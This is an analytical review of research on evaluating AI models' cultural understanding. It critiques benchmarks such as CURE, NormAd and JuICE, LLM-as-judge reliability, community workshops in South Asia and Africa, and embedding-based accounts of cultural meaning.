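Vo and Koyejo tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), two Llama models, two Qwen models and DeepSeek V3. Each model answered 1,000 randomly chosen items from each dataset in both modes, for a total of 80,000 responses. All ten models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are more useful for judging the method than for judging what current models can do.

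| Score | Dataset | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | NormAd | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | SpecNorm | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | CASA | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | CultureBank | 0.30–0.81 |

These numbers are ambiguous because Vo and Koyejo write that GPT-5 scored each explanation anywhere between 0 and 1, but in the instructions they print, they ask it for YES or NO. A coverage of 0.55 could therefore mean that 55% of the explanations passed or, if GPT-5 gave partial credit, that nearly every explanation was about half right.

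The neutral stories in NormAd cause another problem for coverage. Rao and colleagues based them on norms from a different part of the world, so that the country's own etiquette would not apply. In a neutral story about Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and shares it with someone who arrives unexpectedly. Its attached rule is that guests may compliment the food whatever they think of it. A good explanation would be that Alex neither followed nor broke any particular norm, which cannot match a rule about compliments. Rao and colleagues generated equal numbers of "yes", "no" and "neutral" stories, so if Vo and Koyejo kept the neutral ones, as the size of their dataset suggests, even perfect explanations might score only about 0.67.

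The connotation scores are probably too high, for a different reason. Vo and Koyejo told the model in their prompt that it was an expert on the connotations of symbols in the country, and that it must explain any symbols or taboos in the request. GPT-4o scored close to 0.8. Qiu and colleagues gave the models no warning that a request might be a problem. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4o recognised the broken norm in 18% of the offending shopping requests and 57% of the questions for discussion forums. When it acted as a shopping agent, the figure was 8%. The two studies scored responses differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But much of the difficulty with the clock is noticing that there is anything to explain, and Vo and Koyejo's prompt removes most of that difficulty. A shopper who doesn't know about the taboo would not think to add such an instruction.

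### Whether labels overestimate competence

Vo and Koyejo's F1 scores give mixed support to their conclusion that label-only tests systematically overestimate cultural competence. Micro-F1 was usually higher in thin (label-only) mode, with NormAd as the exception. But macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, averaged lower in thin mode (0.67) than in thick mode (0.74).

Both results can be true because "yes" is the right answer to 65% of the SpecNorm questions. A model that always answered "yes" would get a micro-F1 of 0.65 but a macro-F1 of only 0.39. If it began to answer "no" more often, it could miss a few of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and gain many of those whose correct answer is "no". Rao and colleagues had found that models recognise acceptable behaviour better than unacceptable behaviour. Asking for reasons may make them less likely to approve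 of everything.

The scoring method also changed between the two modes, which makes the comparison unreliable. A program scored the labels in thin mode, while an LLM judge scored the responses in thick mode. The printed thick prompts for CASA and CultureBank ask the model to help a user, not to answer yes or no. For at least these two datasets, the thick-mode F1 therefore presumably depends on whether the judge thought the advice was correct. A generous judge could produce the whole difference between 0.67 and 0.74.

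Vo and Koyejo also treat the smaller spread of scores in thick mode as a sign that this mode is more stable. The range of the middle half of macro-F1 scores was 55% narrower. This appears to be the spread between models, in which case the narrower range could equally mean that the test is worse at telling good models from bad ones. Vo and Koyejo could have measured stability more directly by giving the same model the same items several times.

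Uzor and colleagues provide better evidence that scoring models on labels overstates their ability. They asked eight models the same 59 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria, in English and Igbo, both as multiple choice and as open questions to be answered with a two-to-four-sentence explanation. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% on multiple choice and 26.0% on explanations. When the questions were in English, most of the explanations were mainly made up.

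Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of recall rather than of explaining. Without the options, a model has to recall something it could previously recognise, which people find harder too. One linguist, a native Igbo speaker, rated all the explanations, and another speaker might have rated them differently. Even so, the questions were the same in both formats, and a drop from 87% to 2% is too large to dismiss.

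### Four scores on four datasets

Vo and Koyejo call their four scores "orthogonal", meaning that the scores measure skills that develop independently. Their design cannot show this, because they calculated each score on a different dataset. If a model scores 0.50 for coverage and 0.71 for coherence, it may be better at coherence, or the CultureBank questions may be easier. They also write that better prompts could improve coherence without fixing specificity, but they report no experiment testing this.

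The few scores reported for individual models suggest that at least two of the skills are correlated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored worst on both connotation and coherence, while GPT-4o and the larger of the two Qwen models did well on both. Ten models are too few to be sure, but this pattern would be unexpected if the scores were independent.

Uzor and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every explanation four scores. Several models scored close to the maximum for linguistic quality and close to zero for cultural accuracy, so these two scores clearly measure different things. But accuracy and richness (cultural depth) received identical scores on all 1,415 explanations. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong explanation cannot be rich. This does not explain why the scores also matched on correct explanations, some of which should have been accurate but brief. The rater may in effect have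 given the same mark twice. Vo and Koyejo could not have noticed an overlap like this, because no explanation in their study received more than one of the four scores.

### How far to trust the judge

All the thick scores depend on GPT-5's judgement, so Vo and Koyejo had three trained annotators score 400 responses, 100 from each dataset, with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators ranged from 0.65 for specificity to 0.79 for connotation. Correlations between GPT-5's scores and the annotators' ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. On whether a response was correct overall, kappa was 0.79 between GPT-5 and the annotators, and 0.82 among the annotators.

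In 78 of the 400 cases, people and the judge disagreed strongly. The most common cause, in 38% of these disagreements, was a fine distinction between subgroups. In 32%, norms conflicted and the scoring did not account for an unstated priority between them. In 24%, a long explanation was mistaken for a logical one. Vo and Koyejo then combined several gradings for specificity and adjusted coherence for length, which raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81. They do not report trying these corrections on new responses.

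These are good figures for a narrow task. The instructions for coverage and specificity supply the documented norm, so a scorer only has to decide whether an explanation matches it. The task didn't require first-hand knowledge of the customs of 145 countries, which three people could hardly have. The audit shows that GPT-5 recognises a paraphrase about as well as a person does, but not whether the norm is true or the explanation is good. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar result for two other judges, which agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether a response fitted a documented norm and were usually stricter when they disagreed.

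Other researchers found model judges less reliable on cultural content. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with their human rater's and found a weighted kappa of 0.83 for linguistic quality but below 0.12 for both cultural accuracy and richness, where the model was far too generous. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small models acting as judges also gave higher marks than people did for the cultural relevance of texts that models had adapted for Indian readers. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) found moderate agreement between a model judge and two Indonesian annotators on the quality of test questions. The judge was better at recognising good questions than at catching bad ones.

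The most thorough test of judges is *JuICE* (2026), which also covers much newer models. For this study, 44 native speakers marked errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One Indonesian story presents jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, but an Indonesian reader associates it with funerals and ceremonies. The researchers call verifiable mistakes thin errors, and they count this one as thick because no fact in the sentence is wrong.

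The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51 at finding the errors, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.50. The six best judges found between 38% and 69% of the factual inaccuracies about a culture, 25% to 55% of the errors of connotation, and 19% to 31% of the cases where essential context was missing. An error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed, so some of the judges' false alarms may have been real errors that one checker did not accept. This would lower the judges' precision, but it does not explain why they missed so many errors that people did agree on. Gemma 4 found more of the thick errors when it was given definitions and examples of each kind of error, but its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

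GPT-5's task in CURE was easier because it had an answer key, but a judge that relies on a key can miss false claims that the key doesn't cover. *JuICE* tried the scoring method that Shi and colleagues had used for CultureBank, in which a judge decides whether a response supports a documented norm. A model had written that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge accepted this as consistent with the norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but Korean annotators objected that no such desserts exist. The coverage instructions have the same weakness, because they penalise an explanation that omits or changes part of the norm but do not mention one that states the norm correctly and adds something false.

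### One norm for each story

Using a single gold norm also assumes that each situation has only one right explanation, much as the cultural quizzes assume that a group agrees on one right answer. An Egyptian reader might think that close friends don't need to be formal with each other and that Tom would be delighted by the empty plate. A model that gave this reading would be marked wrong on both the label and the explanation.

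For each statement in CultureBank, Shi and colleagues recorded what share of the comments behind it agreed with it, because people within a group often see a practice differently. Some South Africans, for example, find it frustrating to work out prices and taxes separately, while others don't mind. The coherence instructions include a norm but not how many people accept it.

Hershcovich and colleagues suggest a way to score explanations when several are defensible. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which the narrator compares old Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may connect the image with her approaching death, while another may find gentle comedy in her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Scholars who prefer one reading can still recognise that the text supports the other. Hershcovich and colleagues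 therefore propose judging separately whether a response contains errors such as invented evidence, how well its evidence supports its reading, and how plausible experts find that reading. A test that only checks whether a response matches one norm merges all three. A trial is still needed to show whether experts can make these judgements consistently.

Vo and Koyejo's coherence score requires an explanation to deal with a particular person in a particular situation, as Geertz wanted interpretations to do. Geertz refused, in *Thick Description*, to treat coherence as the main test of an interpretation, but by coherence he meant the neatness of a whole cultural system. His warning applies better to the long explanations in the audit that passed for logical ones.

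Vo and Koyejo could reply to all these objections that a rough score for explanations is better than none. A model might answer "no" about Michael's dinner because it wrongly treats finishing one's food as greedy. Its label would get full marks, and only its explanation would reveal the mistake. Their instructions also go some way towards the explicit standards that Geertz found missing from anthropology. Anyone can see what passes and dispute it, which most interpretive scholars have not made possible.

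This is a good defence of asking for explanations, but not of the conclusions about overestimation and independent skills. An explanation is also weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than it appears because, as Hershcovich and colleagues point out, what a model writes may differ from the computation that produced its answer. A model could guess "no" and then write a convincing account of Egyptian table manners. The thick scores measure how good the account is, which matters to a user who wants advice, but not how the model chose its label.

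### What a fairer test would vary

A researcher could test whether labels overestimate competence by asking for a label in both modes and marking it with the same program, so that only the request for an explanation differs. Applying all four scores to every explanation would show whether the scores measure different things. Running CASA with and without the instruction to explain symbols would separate noticing a taboo from knowing what it means.

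In NormAd, Rao and colleagues gave models the same story with only the country's name, with the country and a general value such as respect for the host, or with the exact rule of thumb. Even with the rule, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with about 96% for two graduate students. If Vo and Koyejo added the rule to their prompt, they could tell whether a model's coverage was low because it didn't know the norm or because it explained the norm badly.

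The judge needs its own test, using explanations that people have written to mislead it. Some would be accurate but brief, and others long, fluent and wrong. Uzor and colleagues suggest contrasts of this kind to find out whether accuracy and richness can vary independently. A judge that scored the long, wrong explanations higher would be unsuitable, even if it agreed closely with people on ordinary responses.

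Evaluators should also vary the situation while keeping the behaviour the same. In a second version of the dinner, Tom could tell his guests that he is leaving in the morning for a month and hates to throw food away. Michael still empties his plate, but he is now doing his host a favour, and a model's explanation is inadequate if it only repeats the rule about leaving food. Egyptian readers would have to decide whether the favour makes the empty plate acceptable, and they might disagree with each other.

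## Evaluation by the people whose culture is represented

In Geertz's terms, only members of a culture can make first-order interpretations of it, so Egyptian readers have a special role in judging Michael's empty plate. Anyone else who scores a model's account of an Egyptian dinner relies on what Egyptians have told somebody. A test of interpretation therefore needs members of the culture at some point, and if they are brought in late, they can only answer questions that other people chose.

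Members of a culture can be wrong about how a model represents it. A Pakistani who comments on a generated picture of Lahore is judging an outsider's account of the city, as a villager from Tihingan would be if he read Geertz's essay on Balinese cockfighting. Geertz's comparison of the cockfight with *Macbeth* might have baffled the villager. That would be a reason to doubt the comparison but would not refute it, because people can use symbols in ways they have never described.

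### Workshops in South Asia

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge generated images of their own cultures. Eleven people took part in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited them and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India.

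Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and the participants commented on them on their own. The researchers asked whether each image was a good representation, and deliberately left both "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met for workshops of about four hours, where they discussed the images and tried to improve them by rewording the prompts.

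Automatic measures usually compare a generated image with reference photographs, or count features such as skin tone and gender. The participants noticed much more, and Qadri and colleagues sorted their comments into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks as it should | The generator could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
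| Missingness | Whether familiar things are absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka had no beaches, post offices or railway stations |
| Specificity | Whether details fit this group and not a neighbouring one | Long dresses and hijabs looked more Arab than Pakistani |
| Coherence | Whether people, objects and behaviour belong together | Tamil dress and Chinese-looking lanterns appeared at a Sinhalese New Year |
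| Connotation | What the image conveys about the people in it | Beards on all the men repeated a Western stereotype of Pakistanis |

Only incorrectness resembles what automatic measures test, since an image of the Lotus Tower, for example, can be checked against a photograph. Judging coherence requires knowing what people do in particular places. One image showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan. A participant objected that women go there to protest, and these women looked as if they had come for a picnic. An Indian participant rejected a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody does that. A program could recognise the women, the jewellery and the boats without detecting either problem.

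Vo and Koyejo took the names of three of their CURE scores from this list. Qadri and colleagues did not apply any automatic measure to the participants' images, so their contrast between the two kinds of evaluation is based on examples like these.

### Disagreement, and knowledge that people cannot put into words

The participants disagreed about what a good image of their culture would be. In Pakistan, one participant asked whether the group wanted images of their cities to be "very clean", without electricity poles. Another thought ambassadors would want such pictures, but the group would rather keep the poles and the stray cats. They also argued over pictures of women in traditional clothes. One participant said women do dress like this in the bazaar, and that a picture should represent the culture and not a small minority. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture,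 and that one in four could show a woman from a modern part of society.

That reply suggests a partial solution. The two participants disagree about what one picture should show, but both might accept a set of four that included different women. An evaluator who asks them to score each image separately would record only the disagreement.

Qadri and colleagues think there is no objective ideal of representation to measure, so they don't regard disagreement as a fault in the method. They think discussion helps people work out what they want an image to do. They had participants comment alone first, which preserved opinions that a confident speaker might otherwise have swayed. They don't report how many people changed their minds during the workshops or why, so it is hard to tell persuasion from social pressure.

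In some discussions, participants simply supplied facts. A participant from northern Pakistan described how people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another, from nearby Gilgit, knew the festival for its music and sports, and a woman from Punjab had never heard of people celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. If any one of them had been the only annotator for Pakistan, the annotations would have omitted or misrepresented Nauroz as the others knew it.

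Members can also overstate what they know. One Indian woman rejected images of Punjabi women with covered heads, saying that she no longer saw this even in villages. Her remark is good evidence that the images looked dated to her, but weak evidence of what women in Punjabi villages wear, which a visit or a survey would better establish.

Participants sometimes knew that an image was wrong but could not explain why. They said "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Qadri and colleagues infer that a written scoring guide cannot contain all such knowledge. This seems right, but developers can do little with such remarks. A facilitator could learn more by changing one detail of the image at a time, such as by removing the jewellery from the women at the press club, and asking again. The participants might still be unable to state the rule, but their reactions would show which details mattered.

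Thirty of the 37 participants were under 35, and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Older or less educated people might care less about whether an image makes Pakistan look modern. Qadri and colleagues say that they chose participants for variety and do not claim that the results generalise. They hope other researchers will find the approach transferable, meaning useful in a different setting after checking that it fits. This is a reasonable defence of the five dimensions, which an evaluator in Peru could try out, but it would not support a claim about how most Pakistanis want to appear.

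They recommend matching the method to the question, with photo comparisons for landmarks and discussion among members of the culture for norms and connotations. They also want members to help choose the categories, and evaluators to encourage argument instead of averaging out disagreements. They admit that this takes time and is hard to scale, but respond that the variety of people's judgements shows the limits of scale itself. This only partly answers the objection, because a developer who releases several models a year still needs a way to tell whether each new one is worse than the last.

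### Conditions for a culturally meaningful answer

Orlowski and colleagues reach similar conclusions about language models by argument rather than a pilot study. They criticize developers for treating culture as the sum of many data points, for never defining what a good answer would be, and for sidelining the social scientists who have studied culture for decades. Without a definition, they argue, the standard for a good answer ends up coming from the model's data, which nobody collected with a theory in mind.

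The first criticism agrees with the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues. The second is overstated. Orlowski and colleagues also complain that benchmarks define a good answer as one that resembles a list of cultural facts. That may be a poor definition, but it came from the people who wrote or selected those lists, not from the model.

They then set three conditions, each of which they consider necessary:

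- The model must represent a limited cultural context that suits its intended use. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks, so no model could cover all of it.
- The model must be able to produce "thick outputs", answers that convey layers of meaning such as formality, hierarchy and respect.
- The answer must fit the context and intention in the user's prompt.

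*Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter version of the argument by Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, gives Indonesian business culture and Vietnamese family dynamics as examples of suitably limited contexts. Suppose a Dutch manager asks a model for a two-line message declining an Indonesian colleague's wedding invitation. The model could write an excellent page about respect in Indonesian offices and still fail the third condition, because the manager wanted two lines.

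Orlowski and colleagues conclude from this condition that cultural alignment belongs to individual interactions, not to models, and that it is users who find cultural meaning in an answer. General benchmarks are therefore not enough. But the user in this example is the manager, who can judge whether the message suits his purpose but not whether it would hurt his colleague. An Indonesian reader has to judge how it would come across. Their argument depends on both people's judgments but does not distinguish between them.

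They advise collecting data from interviews and focus groups, training raters to recognise culturally grounded answers, and building new benchmarks for thick outputs. They answer the worry that this task has no end by asking only that a model handle social situations about as well as an ordinary person does, not with perfect fluency. Without a trial, it remains unclear whether trained raters would agree on which answers are thick.

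### Asking thousands of people what matters

A survey can reach more people than a workshop. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby et al., 2026) reports an online survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. Respondents answered an open question about which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani et al., 2026) compares the answers from nine of these countries with what language models write.

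The model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted people's answers into 11 categories, called facets, such as cuisine, sports and religious rituals, with "other" for the rest. The researchers checked 258 answers and found 97% of the labels correct. Each country's "importance vector" lists the share that each facet received.

They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country, five times each, for 425 answers per country from each model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to record every facet that an answer mentioned, and also turned these totals into shares. They compared the two lists using Pearson's r, cosine similarity and mean squared error. Cosine similarity is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have no facet in common. Mean squared error averages the squared gaps, so a gap of 40 percentage points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 10.

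The table gives people's shares for four of the facets, and the model whose answers came closest to theirs.

| Country | Buildings and places | Customs | Cuisine | Values and beliefs | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 32% | 18% | 11% | 12% | Gemini |
| France | 36% | 10% | 14% | 5% | GPT-4o |
| Germany | 40% | 13% | 6% | 9% | Gemini |
| India | 48% | 16% | 1% | 9% | Gemini |
| Indonesia | 48% | 21% | 2% | 3% | Gemini |
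| Italy | 50% | 7% | 11% | 4% | GPT-4o |
| Japan | 56% | 12% | 5% | 6% | Gemini |
| Mexico | 53% | 17% | 11% | 2% | GPT-4o |
| South Korea | 44% | 14% | 4% | 10% | Gemini |

Claude scored lowest throughout. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's answers less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. All three models' answers covered the facets much more evenly than people's did. The models' errors were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.97 between models. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the models' shared training data, and compare it to a tourist's view of a country.

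Much of the gap probably comes from the method. The printed instructions for labelling people's answers ask for a single facet, but a model's answer counted towards every facet it mentioned. The shares fit these instructions, since the Japanese figures correspond to exactly 320 labels for 320 respondents. However, some of the published examples carry several labels, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. Suppose the model and everyone in a country always answer "temples, food and festivals", and the labeller files each person's answer under buildings. People's answers are then recorded as 100% buildings and the model's as one third each for buildings, food and festivals, so the cosine similarity is only 0.58.

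The prompts increase the difference because many of them ask a model to tell everything it knows about a country. If an answer mentions all 11 facets, each gets a 9% share. To match Japan's 56% for buildings, a model's average answer would have to mention fewer than two facets. The researchers acknowledge that people and models answered different questions, and say they wanted prompts like those of real users. That justifies studying such prompts, but a Japanese person given the same prompt would also mention more than buildings.

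The near-identical errors have a similar explanation. Each error is the model's share minus people's share. If all three models give roughly equal shares to everything, subtracting the same uneven human figures from each will produce almost the same errors, whatever the models were trained on.

The comparison with tourists also fits the human answers better than the researchers suggest. They argue that models neglect people's deeper social priorities, yet nearly half of people's answers concerned buildings and places, including the Colosseum and the Berlin Wall. The question may have encouraged such answers by mentioning artefacts first. When van Liemt and colleagues gave the same respondents a list of social identities and asked which three mattered most to their culture, religion or tradition came first overall, with 48%, so people's priorities evidently depend on what they are asked.

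The single label also separates things that respondents had grouped together. One Japanese person listed shrines, temples, visits to graves, the Obon festival and the first shrine visit of the New Year. A shrine probably matters to this person because of what people do there, and that reason is closer to what Geertz wanted to know than a percentage for architecture.

In each country surveyed, at least 23% of respondents thought that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI. A Nigerian respondent named prayers, and one in Cameroon named ancestral libations. To them, an accurate picture of the ritual would be worse than a refusal, a preference that an ordinary benchmark cannot capture. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities, so a low figure for a whole country does not show that a ritual is safe to depict.

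### Turning members' judgements into reusable tests

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried to record community members' knowledge so that it could be used without them present. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people, some of them blind or partially sighted people in Britain and the others residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed pictures of six objects and listed what a good picture needs. The researchers turned the lists into yes-or-no criteria, and an image passed only if it met all of them. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people.

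The participants had knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. When the researchers asked it to write criteria for a braille notetaker, it required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person cannot use. The workshops' criteria also worked on images from generators that the participants had never seen. They showed, for instance, that one newer model added unusual decorations to the mridangam, a South Indian drum. This is the best answer so far to the objection that members' judgements stop being useful once the model they judged is replaced.

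This approach has drawbacks. Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, and the researchers dropped the most contested criteria, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own values. The remaining criteria mostly concern what an object looks like and whether it would work, so evaluators using them would not have caught the picnic at the press club.

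Using GPT-4o to apply the criteria caused further errors. It agreed with the researchers on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object, but these figures overstate its accuracy because most images failed the criteria. GPT-4o accepted only 22% of the pictures of pallanguzhi, a board game, that the researchers had accepted. It also accepted 17% of the pictures of Kerala's snake boats, although none of them met the criteria.

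Another approach uses no written criteria, which suits people who recognise a bad image but cannot explain why it is bad. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with organisations of blind people in Kenya and of people of short stature in Kenya and the United States. Each organisation had already assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. One leader from each then rated about 300 generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the ratings.

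The trained models scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits its prompt, scored between 0.02 and 0.13. These results are direct evidence for the contrast that Qadri and colleagues drew from examples. The trained models' advantage over LLaVAScore, the best existing measure, was smaller and could be due to chance.

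The researchers let one leader speak for each community because each organisation chose its leader, who had first built agreement among members about how they wanted to appear. This can look like the usual mistake of treating annotators as representatives, but the process gives the ratings an authority that those of five strangers from a recruitment website would lack. It may also hide the views of members who disagreed. When the leader of the Kenyan blind organisation rated images a second time, the ratings were not fully consistent with the first set (weighted kappa 0.54). The test images came from the same three generators as the training images, so the study does not show whether the scores would hold for a new generator.

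Members of a culture need more time to judge stories than pictures of single objects. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, recruited 19 people from five African communities to judge illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Each person spent a week practising on 20 stories and then assessed 40 more. The researchers also held 15 focus groups of about two hours each. This work covered 199 stories, all on the same subject.

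Ochieng and colleagues then checked whether five newer models, including GPT-5.5, could take over the scoring. For Luo stories, the models' scores correlated with members' at 0.82 to 0.89. For Xhosa stories, no model's scores correlated reliably with members', and for Xichangana stories, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a scale of 100. The researchers therefore recommend using a model only where comparison with members' scores has shown that it can be trusted. This saves work in Luo, but only after Luo readers have provided scores for that comparison.

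Members' approval can also mislead. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), annotators from different cultures chose between morals for the same story. Among human-written morals, they tended to prefer those from their own culture. But they preferred morals written by language models to the human-written ones, even though the models' morals covered a narrower range of interpretations. An evaluator who asks only which version people like best may be measuring polish. Asking what is wrong with each version, as the workshops in South Asia did, makes people more likely to point out problems such as the picnic.

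## Whether a language model can interpret culture itself

Members of a culture have limited time to judge AI models, and trained ethnographers are even scarcer, so some researchers have asked whether a language model could do part of the interpreting. Geertz's theory gives some reason to think it could. If meaning is public, an interpreter does not need access to anyone's private thoughts. People have written down much of what they say and do in public, and models learn from text that includes sermons, wedding advice, court reports, jokes, and complaints about jokes in bad taste. A model trained on all this should have learned something about what symbols mean to the people who use them, but researchers disagree about how much.

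### Cultural associations as directions in space

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had shown that text contains shared associations. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, giving its position in a space. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up close together if both often appear near "work" or "job", even if "doctor" and "lawyer" never appear in the same text.

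Word vectors can capture an association with social class. For a toy example with two numbers per word, suppose we count how often each of four words appears near "mansion" and near "debt" in a collection of texts.

| Word | Near "mansion" | Near "debt" |
|---|---|---|
| rich | 8 | 2 |
| poor | 2 | 8 |
| golf | 7 | 3 |
| boxing | 3 | 7 |

Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" gives (6, −6), a direction that runs from poverty to wealth. We compare a sport with this direction by calculating the cosine of the angle between the direction and the sport's vector. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. For golf it is (7 × 6 − 3 × 6)/(√58 × √72), or about 0.37, and for boxing it is about −0.37. The texts therefore associate golf with wealth and boxing with poverty. Nobody labelled either sport, and the association can emerge even if "golf"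 never appears beside "rich".

Real embeddings often have 300 or more numbers per word, which a small neural network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to "queen". Kozlowski and colleagues compared the positions of words along dimensions of class, gender and race with survey answers, and found that the positions reflected widely shared associations. Golf leaned towards wealth in real texts too, and boxing leaned away from it.

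This is a connotation in the ordinary sense, and the method recovers it without a codebook. But these embeddings give "golf" the same vector whether a banker is inviting a client to play or a comedian is mocking the banker for playing. Newer models recalculate each word's vector from the words around it, which helps distinguish the two uses if the text makes the mockery recognisable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) extend the idea to whole cultures. They start from Geertz and other interpretive anthropologists and propose treating culture as a high-dimensional field in which texts, images, sounds and habits all have positions. A person's outlook is a path through this field, and people share a culture to the extent that their paths cluster together and apart from others. On this view, a researcher can measure whether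 a nation, a company or a family has a distinct culture, whereas many benchmark builders assume that nations do.

Guilbeault and colleagues' best evidence is that models can predict some things people have not yet said. They cite Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), who found that GPT-3, trained on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic, predicted the arguments that Republicans and Democrats later made about vaccine mandates. The model had evidently learned more than a list of past opinions. Models are much worse at reproducing how individuals within a group differ, because training compresses many people's words into general patterns. Guilbeault and colleagues accept this and argue that it matters little for predicting large trends. It matters more for Geertz's aim of explaining specific acts. A good map of associations might place a seizure of sheep close to a claim for damages, but it would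 not show whether a particular sheikh would help a particular trader.

They also warn that measuring a culture may make its future harder to predict, because the models that describe it are now used to write, advise and persuade within it. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle. They argue by analogy with physics, and some of their evidence, such as the decline in quality of models trained on other models' output, is indirect.

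Geertz might have objected to representing meaning as geometry. He thought a symbol got its meaning from its role in people's lives, and a word's vector consists entirely of its relations to other words. A defender can reply that writing is also part of people's lives. An invitation to play golf is a use of the word "golf", and an embedding summarises very many such uses. This reply is good for words but weaker for acts such as lifting the lid off a teapot to ask for water, which people in Hong Kong do without comment and write about mostly when explaining it to strangers.

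### Making meaning legible

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, want to use language models to interpret more of human life than scholars could read about. They take the idea of legibility from the political scientist James C. Scott. A government cannot ask every citizen what they want, so it collects standard figures and misses whatever those figures leave out. Similarly, a music service records how often someone played a song, but not whether they were working or with friends, or what they liked about it.

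Kommers and colleagues argue that large organisations can act only on information in a form they can process, which until now has mostly meant numbers. Producing comparable numbers requires standardisation, which removes the context that meaning depends on. Scholars can preserve this context by writing thick descriptions. For example, Bronisław Malinowski explained why Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects gave their holders status, which no price would have shown. But there are too few such scholars to describe the lives of millions of hospital patients or social media users. Since language models can write and process descriptions in words, Kommers and colleagues propose that they work with human experts as cultural critics "at scale".

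The argument depends on whether models can write good thick descriptions, which they treat as an open question. They identify five difficulties:

- Meaning exists only in context, and a list of variables such as country and language cannot replace it. A swastika means one thing in western Europe and another in a Buddhist country.
- A symbol can have several valid meanings, so a system should keep conflicting interpretations instead of merging them.
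- An interpretation needs both the participants' own terms and a scholar's more distant ones. A gambler talks about hitting it big on a slot machine, while an AI researcher calls the same thing a bandit problem with sparse rewards.
- What something means is a different question from how much it means. A couple can rate their wedding 9 out of 10 for meaningfulness without saying what it meant to them.
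- Meanings keep changing, and models may help to change them, for instance by guiding what people write in their journals.

Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a routine method in social science. A researcher looking for signs of rage in social media posts might define how angry people use punctuation, then score each post from 0 to 3. They suggest that a model could write and apply a new scoring scheme for each situation, while professional coders check a sample. They have not tried this, and they expect it to take more than one research project. The proposal also produces a number, which fits awkwardly with the paper's title. An administrator could go back to the description behind a score of 2, but a busy one would probably look only at the score.

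### What texts leave out

Geertz wrote that an ethnographer turns a passing event into an account that people can consult later. The account preserves some of what people said and did, but a reader cannot ask about anything the writer omitted. Geertz could question the men who bet on the cockfights, whereas a model trained on his essay has only what he chose to include.

People also follow many conventions that they could not state. Orlowski and colleagues argue that a model therefore cannot learn culture from text alone, however long it trains. They expect sound and video to help, but only if someone chooses the recordings with a particular cultural context in mind and makes that context explicit.

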